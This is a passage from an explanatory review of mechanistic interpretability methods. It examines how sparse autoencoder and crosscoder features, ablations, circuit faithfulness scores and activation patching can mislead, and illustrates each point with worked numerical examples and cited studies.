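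A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's own features, because an SAE with largely random directions gets much of the same score. This result doesn't show that the trained SAE has found none of them, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Retraining an autoencoder gives more direct evidence that individual features depend on it. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by the features is more stable than the features themselves. This would make an SAE more trustworthy as a description of a region of the activation space than as a list of the model's concepts.

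### A penalty that made shared features look new

In one case, researchers traced a category of misleading features to a term in the loss. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that compares two models, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. It gives each feature one strength f_j, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. If the base model's direction has almost zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, used these lengths to sort features into base-only, chat-only and shared.

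Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the original crosscoder's penalty could create false chat-only features. The penalty is

Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

where d_j^base and d_j^chat are the two directions for feature j. They identified two ways for this to go wrong.

In what they call complete shrinkage, a concept exists in both models but contributes less in the base model. The penalty can then shrink the base direction to zero, as it removed the strength of 0.15 in the earlier example. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

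In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept between separate features. Suppose a concept has strength f and a direction of length 1 in each model. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1, have a combined penalty of f + f = 2f. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, even though the split version makes it look as if the two models represent different things.

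To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues checked whether a supposedly chat-only feature helped to explain the base model's activations. For feature j, their test, called latent scaling, finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j(x) d_j^chat − h^base(x)‖²

over many inputs x, where h^base(x) is the base model's activation. They calculated the same multiplier for the chat model and divided the base figure by the chat figure. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. If the multipliers were 0.8 and 0.9, for example, the ratio would be 0.89, and the feature would clearly be shared even if the crosscoder had given it a base direction of length zero. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error detects complete shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction itself detects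 latent decoupling.

A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test of whether they were specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer problems. It doesn't directly penalize the length of a direction, and because it limits the number of active features, splitting a shared concept into two leaves fewer for other concepts.

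Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's normal ones. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK crosscoder features ranked as most specific to the chat model, the top half closed 50% of the gap over nine early tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by the lengths of their directions did not identify the important ones, but ranking them by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder's features therefore included both real and false differences between the models.

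The chat-specific features that survived are easy to interpret. One is active on questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57.1 for "When were you scared?" and 15.7 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular reasons for refusing a request. But the test cannot show that further training created these concepts, because the base model may already have had them and activated them on different inputs.

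### Features named for reasoning

Even a feature that belongs to the model may be mislabeled. Several groups have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing SAE activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But certain words, such as "wait" and "therefore", are typical of reasoning text, so this comparison would also select a feature that only detects one of those words.

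*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this from an L1 penalty. Suppose reasoning texts always have a strength of 1 along a direction for "wait". The rest of the reasoning has the same total squared strength, but it varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces the strength for "wait" to 0.8 and removes anything below 0.2, which is about 95% of the other values. By the paper's theorem, at most about 5% of the squared strength of the varied part survives. The paper uses this calculation only as motivation, since real SAEs do not start with a perfect dictionary.

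They then tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset across six open models. For each combination, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

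This range includes features with small effects, and the researchers classified each feature by its strongest response to any of several kinds of insertion. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, inserting a few words into text that contained no reasoning had a large effect on 23% to 66% of the features, which is still a substantial share.

For the features that had not responded to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It proposed what a feature might be detecting, then wrote texts that fitted this pattern but contained no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning texts without changing their meaning. A text without reasoning was a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples. A reworded reasoning text was a counterexample if activation fell below 5% of that maximum.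 The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features analysed this way counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

The insertion test is stronger evidence than the search. It makes the same kind of change to every feature and compares the result with the unchanged text. The search continues until it finds a few failures, and many accurately named features might also fail it. Running the search on features with well-established meanings would show how often it rejects an accurate name. The search is also strict because it requires a feature to be active on all reasoning and nothing else, and a feature can contribute to reasoning without meeting that requirement.

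Ma and colleagues also added three of the features to a model's activations to see whether its reasoning improved, but accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. A strong push along many other directions might also lower accuracy, so the drop does not show what the features represent. The study as a whole gives good reason to distrust the name "reasoning feature" when the only evidence is a difference in activation. It does not show that models lack internal representations of reasoning, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge may be spread across many features.

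### A finding that survived a random dictionary

A random dictionary can also support a finding if the finding is about the model and not about the names of the features. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied how a small amount of further training changed Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses, in this case calls to software functions.

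The researchers took SAE features from layers 14 and 22 and recorded which pairs were active together across 500 texts. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each version of the model. To compare two versions, they calculated

D = 1 − (pairs in both lists) / (pairs in at least one list)

Fine-tuning moved the model a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from its starting point. For comparison, models fine-tuned the same way with different random seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so variation between runs could account for more than half of the apparent change. The rest was consistent, and the result held up in a larger Llama model with a different set of SAEs.

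When the researchers replaced the trained SAE with random directions, they still detected the change. The detection therefore does not depend on the features the SAE learned, although the names of the affected features do. This control was narrower than the main experiment, because it used only one random dictionary and judged the change against repeated runs of another training method instead of SFT. The researchers also warn that features may start or stop activating together without a change in how the model computes its answers. Their tests of the mechanism gave mixed results.

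Another apparent effect of training was already present in the base model. After reinforcement learning, the connections between features were heavily concentrated on a few of them, but Chen and colleagues found the same concentration before it, when the top 1% of features already received 42.7% of the total weight. The comparison with the base model was necessary because a random dictionary might not have exposed the mistake of attributing this concentration to training.

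### Are neurons a better starting point?

Researchers could avoid artifacts of the autoencoder by studying the model's own neurons. They turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things, but work from 2026 suggests they gave up on neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. An MLP computes a long list of neuron activations, then mixes them into a shorter output. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work was wrong to compare SAE features with this output, where each number combines many neurons. When they used the neuron activations instead, circuits with the same performance were about 100 times smaller.

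SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. With the new method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made the circuit about as compact as those made from SAE features. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's performance on the task. In another experiment, the researchers found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as identifying a city's state before naming the state's capital. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

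These results weaken one reason for using SAEs on MLPs, the belief that circuits made of neurons would be much larger. But a small circuit does not imply that each neuron in it has only one purpose, since the same 200 neurons might also do many other things. A neuron is part of the model, so its existence can't be an artifact of training a second network, but a description of what it does can still be an artifact of the method. Even in an untrained network, a neuron may respond mainly to one word, and a label based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may miss what it does on others. Claims about what a neuron represents therefore need many of the same controls as claims about SAE features.

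Neurons also can't replace SAEs everywhere. Arora and colleagues suggest that neuron activations work well because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such function. Heap, Korznikov, Minder and their colleagues all trained their autoencoders on the residual stream. Researchers who study it still need a way to choose directions and have to show that those directions matter to the model.

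## What does removing a component prove?

If removing a component damages a behaviour, the network was probably using that component. But later layers still need an input in its place, so every ablation replaces the component's output with other values, and the result depends partly on which values researchers choose.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed activations

Three replacements are common.

| Ablation | What goes in | What the network loses | How the state can be unnatural |
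|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component carried, including anything constant | Later layers may never have received zeros there |
| Mean | The component's average activation over some reference inputs | Whatever varies across those inputs | The average may match no activation that ever occurs |
| Resample | The component's activation on another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | A normal activation arrives in a run where it doesn't belong |

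Suppose a component outputs 5 for singular subjects and 9 for plural ones. It never outputs zero or the mean, 7, so if we replace its output with either, it is hard to predict what later layers will do. If we instead replace the 5 from a singular sentence with a 9 resampled from a plural one, later layers receive a value the component does produce, but the rest of the network is still processing a singular sentence. The 9 also carries the wrong information, which may do more damage than carrying none.

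The choice of ablation method can determine which components count as part of a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studies a tiny transformer that computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its weights were compiled from a program rather than trained, so the researchers knew how it worked. The network uses one connection only to get each token's position, and the positions are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the network, while resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the output doesn't change.

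Earlier work had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and scored three automatic search methods lower for missing it. All three used resample ablation, under which the connection makes no difference. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using resample ablation and had all three methods search over connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

Work on image classifiers suggests that simple replacements tend to leave information behind or create unnatural inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tests noise, constant values, shuffled patches and other fillers as replacements for the pixels that saliency maps marked as most important. No existing filler tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the classifier's training data. The choice of filler also affected which saliency method scored best, and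 the paper proves that this can happen even with a linear model. For activations, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component's activation with the constant that harms performance least, so that less of the measured damage comes from the replacement itself.

An ablation can also overwrite the wrong numbers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code. In each layer of GPT-2 small, 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, and an output matrix then mixes all 768. The code zeroed 64 numbers after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output instead of one head's entire output. When Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a task of continuing a repeated sequence of words, their effects across the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five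 most important heads did not overlap.

### How faithfulness depends on the ablation

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the full network:

faithfulness = (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (logit difference of the intact network) × 100%

Suppose the intact network has a logit difference of 4.0 on the Mary-and-John sentence, and the circuit contributes 3.0 of it. A component outside the circuit contributes the other 1.0. Of this, 0.6 is a constant preference for "Mary", perhaps because it is the more common name, and 0.4 depends on which name occurs twice. If the contributions simply add up, the same circuit gets three different scores:

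- Zero ablation removes both parts, so faithfulness is 3.0/4.0 = 75%.
- Mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names keeps the constant part, so faithfulness is (3.0 + 0.6)/4.0 = 90%.
- Resample ablation from the sentence with Mary as the giver keeps the constant part and reverses the other, so faithfulness is (3.0 + 0.6 − 0.4)/4.0 = 80%.

Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit,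 the scores were much higher, and in the version that best matched the original hypothesis, the median was well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full network does, which can happen if the ablation removes influences that favour the wrong name.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating a percentage, and calculating a percentage for each prompt first produced substantially higher scores. For example, suppose the full network has logit differences of 4.0 and 1.0 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75%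 and 150%, which average to 112.5%.

The average also hid large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores that extreme can occur when the full network gives the two names nearly equal probabilities, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

These results show that the 87% depends on the test as well as the circuit, not that Wang and colleagues chose the wrong heads. The score is therefore hard to compare with one from a different kind of ablation. This problem is common, because Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier papers and no two used the same procedure. They conclude that an ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only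 has to choose between the names.

Using a single procedure throughout doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same search method. Under ordinary resampling, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

### When another component takes over

Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses. Suppose component A normally supplies the whole answer, and component B supplies it only when A's output is missing. Removing A alone would then leave the answer unchanged.

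| Run | From A | From B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| A removed | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B removed | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone gives a necessity score of 1 − 4.0/4.0 = 0, so a researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both gives a score of 1. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

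A researcher can instead remove A while holding B at its normal output of 0. The logit difference then falls to 0, which shows what A contributes in the intact network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used a related method in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, freezing the attention patterns of small networks during an ablation. The drawback is that the network would never reach this state by itself, because B normally responds when A is removed.

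Compensation of this kind occurs in real language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups to form. They also found that some late MLP layers reduce the score of the most likely next token. If such a layer reduces the score less when that score is already lower, it would also hide some of the damage from an ablation, even though it contains no backup for the missing component.

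Accuracy can also fail to show the damage an ablation does. Huang found that GPT-2 small got 0% of simple addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the repeated-sequence task it scored 99.5%, and an ablation could make the model much less confident without changing many answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall in both situations.

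### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Behaviour preserved.** The circuit should do as well as the full network. On a random input, each should have about an even chance of outscoring the other, and the circuit fails if its chance is clearly outside the range of 40% to 60%.
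- **Localisation.** Removing the circuit should leave nothing relevant to the task. The circuit fails if the scores of the remaining network still vary with those of the intact network from input to input.
- **Minimality.** The circuit should have no unnecessary connections. The researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of its connections, then repeat this many times. The circuit fails if removing one of its own connections has no more effect than removing these random additions.

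They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained networks. The greater-than circuit continues text such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, and the induction circuit continues repeated text.

| Circuit | Behaviour preserved | Localisation | Minimality |
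|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The first test is so strict that a circuit recovering exactly 95% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, because the full network would outscore it every time. A pass means only that the test detected no violation, which is more likely with little data. The researchers did not measure how often the first two tests miss a real violation. Of the four circuits from trained networks, only two passed any test, and both were small circuits from toy transformers. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits, which came from GPT-2 small, passed none.

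The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits did better in a comparison with random circuits. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But both were larger than necessary, since removing about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

For the same two tasks, removing the circuit by replacing its activations did more damage than replacing the activations of the whole model. This happened when the replacements came from a similar sentence with the key words changed, but not under zero ablation. Replacing all the activations gives the model's normal output for the other sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit's mixes activations from two sentences, so some of the damage may come from the mixture. Shi and colleagues conclude that this measure alone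 can't establish a circuit's quality.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Using the same prompts to rank heads and to report the top heads' effect is an example of what statisticians call double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman calling it "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

Huang avoided it by using one set of 100 word sequences to pick the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and another 100 to measure their effect. On the new sequences, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had an average as large as the chosen five.

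This result shows that the top five heads have a real and unusually large effect, but the model could need them for almost everything. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. When a ranking is that stable, the top five will nearly always beat five random heads, whatever their function.

Huang tested this by subtracting the heads' effect on addition problems from their effect on the repeated sequences. The difference was 0.139 (p = 0.078), and in a larger run planned in advance it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads affect this task, but the evidence doesn't show that they are specific to it. These experiments also used zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from the unusual state it creates.

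To learn how good a result the search would find if there were no real effect, researchers have to put the null model through the search as well. Holding out data doesn't answer this question. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of machine learning on repeated measurements of the same people, tested this in simulations with no real effect, where an analyst chose the best of eight candidate models. Shuffling the labels and refitting only the winning model gave a false positive 24% of the time. Repeating the choice among all eight after each shuffle reduced this to 4%.

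Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied this kind of null to attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 Bs and Cs in random order, then asked it to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, but the model's preference between them changes when the prompt contains 150 Bs instead of 50. The researchers searched the model's 384 heads for a set of up to 12 that accounts for this change. The search favours heads that shrink the change when removed and reproduce it when patched from one kind of prompt to the other.

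To estimate how well the search would do by chance, the researchers paired each prompt containing 50 Bs with a matching one containing 150. Then, 99 times, they randomly swapped the labels within pairs and repeated the entire search. The p-value was 0.01, the lowest that 99 repetitions allow, so the search would be unlikely to do as well if the number of Bs made no difference.

The null applied to only one of the four ways of ordering the letters. In the other three, a given number of Bs always produces the same prompt, so there was only one distinct pair. Li and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that the chosen heads are the only ones that would work.

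They tested the usefulness of such heads more directly by changing the task. They chose eight heads using letter prompts that ended in a yes-or-no question, then removed them while the model judged which of two claims more written reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen using the written reports. The heads matter beyond the letter prompts, but they may help the model say yes or no rather than weigh evidence, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

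A result from one model may not carry over to another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected and ablated attention heads for four tasks in three models with about a billion parameters or more. The procedure worked across models but did not identify the same circuit in each.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

Research on induction heads shows how several of these problems can combine. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the model should continue with "down". Induction heads seemed a natural explanation because, when a token has occurred before, they attend to the token that followed it last time and make the model more likely to repeat that token.

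Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this measure improved when induction heads appeared during training and worsened when the researchers ablated those heads. But the measure can be misleading. Ablating most other heads seemed to improve in-context learning because it damaged the model's ordinary predictions, which left more for the context to add.

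Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later tested whether models could learn tasks from examples. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they gave Llama-3-8B ten examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Zeroing the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 68.6%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 78.4%.

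Removing random heads for comparison controls for the amount of damage, but not for other properties that induction heads might share. One possibility is that they also carry a function vector, an activation that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find heads that carry one, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged each head's activation over normal prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They scored induction separately, by how strongly each head attended to the right place in a repeated sequence of random tokens.

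Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score overlapped little with the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the other five had 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating induction heads could therefore remove function-vector heads as well, especially when the ablation covered up to 20% of all heads.

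To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially. They mainly used mean ablation, but the findings also held when they substituted zeros or activations from other heads. They identified function-vector heads on one set of tasks and tested them on another.

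The comparison still gives function-vector heads an advantage. Yin and Steinhardt selected them because they help the model answer this kind of prompt, but selected induction heads only for where they attend in random text. This makes it less surprising that removing function-vector heads does more damage. The small effect of removing induction heads also doesn't prove that they contribute nothing, since function-vector heads might compensate for their loss.

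Part of the original finding still holds. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on learning from examples. But the broader claim, that induction heads are the main way larger models learn tasks from their prompts, does not hold.

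Induction heads may also matter during training, which ablating a finished model can't reveal. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

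## What does copying an activation from another input prove?

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. It is more selective than ablation because researchers choose two inputs that differ in one respect. If the copy changes the output, the activation carried a difference between the inputs that can affect the output. What else the result proves depends on the choice of inputs, the direction of the copy and the measure of success.

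### Scoring one patching experiment

Take the earlier Mary-and-John example, but copy in the other direction. The source prompt is now the original sentence, with a logit difference of 4.0, and the base prompt is the version with Mary as the giver, with a logit difference of −4.0. Suppose that overwriting one head's activation in the base run with the one from the source run moves the difference to 2.0. Then

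normalised score = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (2.0 + 4.0) / (4.0 + 4.0) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's output. Researchers repeat the copy for every head, or for every layer and token position, and look for the places with the highest scores.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran this experiment on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They copied the activations of the S-Inhibition Heads, which, in the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from the repeated name. The score was 1.04, so these heads carried enough information to reverse the model's answer.

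A component that treats both prompts alike scores 0 even if the model can't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country. The choice of base prompt therefore determines what an experiment can find:

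| Names in the base prompt | What differs from "Mary and John …, John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John …, Mary | The right name and its position |
| John and Mary …, Mary | The right name, but not its position |
| Mary and John …, Alice | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob …, Carol | All the names, and whether one repeats |

When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they found at most one of the three Name Mover Heads by patching single heads. When they changed the other two names instead, they found all three with almost every version of the method.

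### The direction of the copy

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run, which is resample ablation, tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation's original value.

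Heimersheim and Nanda show how the two tests can give different results. Suppose the answer depends on components A and B, and a researcher patches only A.

| The answer requires | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

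In each case, one direction misses a component that matters.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the disagreement in GPT-2 small. Write Y(x, m) for the logit difference when the network runs on prompt x but one head's activation comes from prompt m, with c for clean and k for corrupted. The two tests measure

clean into corrupted: Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

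corrupted into clean: Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

Copying a head's activation from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, or from the corrupted prompt into the clean one, swaps the same two activations while the rest of the network processes a different prompt. If the two results differ, the head's effect depends on the rest of the network, and the difference is called the interaction. In a test where the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, copying one Name Mover Head's activation from clean into corrupted raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Copying from corrupted into clean lowered it by only 0.294, so the interaction was 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281.

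Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when the researchers copied activations from the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Only one did when they copied in the other direction, probably because a signal about repetition can't make the model answer "Mary" if the prompt doesn't contain "Mary". Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 when the corrupted prompt used three new names, and 0.919 when it swapped names instead. *how to think about activation patching* explains that after a swap, the model performs the same task on both prompts, so the two directions are nearly symmetrical.

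Measuring an interaction doesn't show what causes it. Removing the Name Mover Heads changed the effects of three of the four backup heads most similar to them by at most 0.02. This is evidence against the natural guess that the Name Mover Head matters little in the clean run because backup heads replace it.

### Noise, swapped names and the choice of metric

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This way they don't need to find a matching prompt, but the noise can disrupt more than the information they want to remove. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, copying the S-Inhibition Heads' activations scored 0.49, compared with 1.04 when they swapped the name.

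The attention of the Name Mover Heads suggests why. On normal sentences, they gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the names reversed. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, and copying the S-Inhibition Heads did not restore the normal pattern. Noise also made a head that detects repeated names appear to hurt performance, although that head normally helps.

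The method of corruption can change which layers look important. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect of patching MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead replaced the landmark with another, such as the Colosseum, the peak was barely visible. Across their settings, this peak was two to five times as high with noise. They do not conclude that the peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacing words where possible, because the model then processes ordinary text.

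The measured effect of patching also depends on the metric. On the same facts, after a replacement, patching had 4.33 times as much effect at the last token of the landmark's name as at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. A given change in logit difference changes probability most near the middle of its range. If only two names compete, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 raises the probability of the right name from 0.2% to 1.8%, while raising it from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

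Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted Mary-and-John runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads for this reason, but found it using the logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, because a patch that merely damages the model can make it less confident in the wrong answer. In the example above, a patch that left the model unable to choose between the names would give a logit difference of 0 and a normalised score of 0.5. A researcher could easily mistake that score for a sign of having found half of the mechanism. Checking the two logits separately helps to show whether the right name's logit increased.

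### Total and indirect effects

Statisticians who study causes distinguish the total effect of changing an input from its indirect effect through one intermediate step. In the worked example, changing the giver moves the logit difference by 8.0, which is the total effect. Copying one head's activation moves it by 6.0, which is the indirect effect through that head. The normalised score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

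These ratios need not add up to 100%. If a signal passes from head A to head B and then to the output, copying either head's activation could restore the whole effect. A high ratio for a late component may therefore mean only that it received the results of earlier ones.

Whole-state patching copies the entire state at a location and uses no learned components. If researchers copy the states at every position of one layer, the effect exactly equals the total effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a short proof for prompts of the same length with aligned tokens. Everything after that layer is computed from the copied states and from things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights and position numbers, so the rest of the patched run, including its output, is identical to the source run.

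Patching a whole layer guarantees a perfect score, so the score is no evidence of what the layer does. It is useful for checking the code and as a reference for smaller patches.

Copying the activation at one position doesn't guarantee that the output will match the source prompt's, because later layers also use the other positions, which still come from the base prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. In a small Qwen model, copying either word's activation at an early layer had about half the effect of copying the whole layer.

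Copying only some of the states can also produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410M, copying the states of both words produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The mixture of the two runs favoured its answer more strongly than either original run did. This happened in only one of the seven models tested, but it means that a score above 100% is not necessarily a mistake.

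### An average that describes no input

Patching results are usually averages over many prompts. Suppose copying a feature's activation moves the logit difference by 3.0 when the repeated name comes first in the sentence and by 0 when it comes second. If the prompts are split evenly between the two orders, the average effect is 1.5, although no prompt has an effect of 1.5.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a similar real case. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for the Mary-and-John task as a whole, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first. The note also reports that a steering direction for support of gun rights had a smooth effect on average, but a considerable fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

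The note recommends reporting the variation between prompts along with the average. Dividing the prompts into groups can help explain the variation, provided researchers choose the groups in advance or test them on new prompts.

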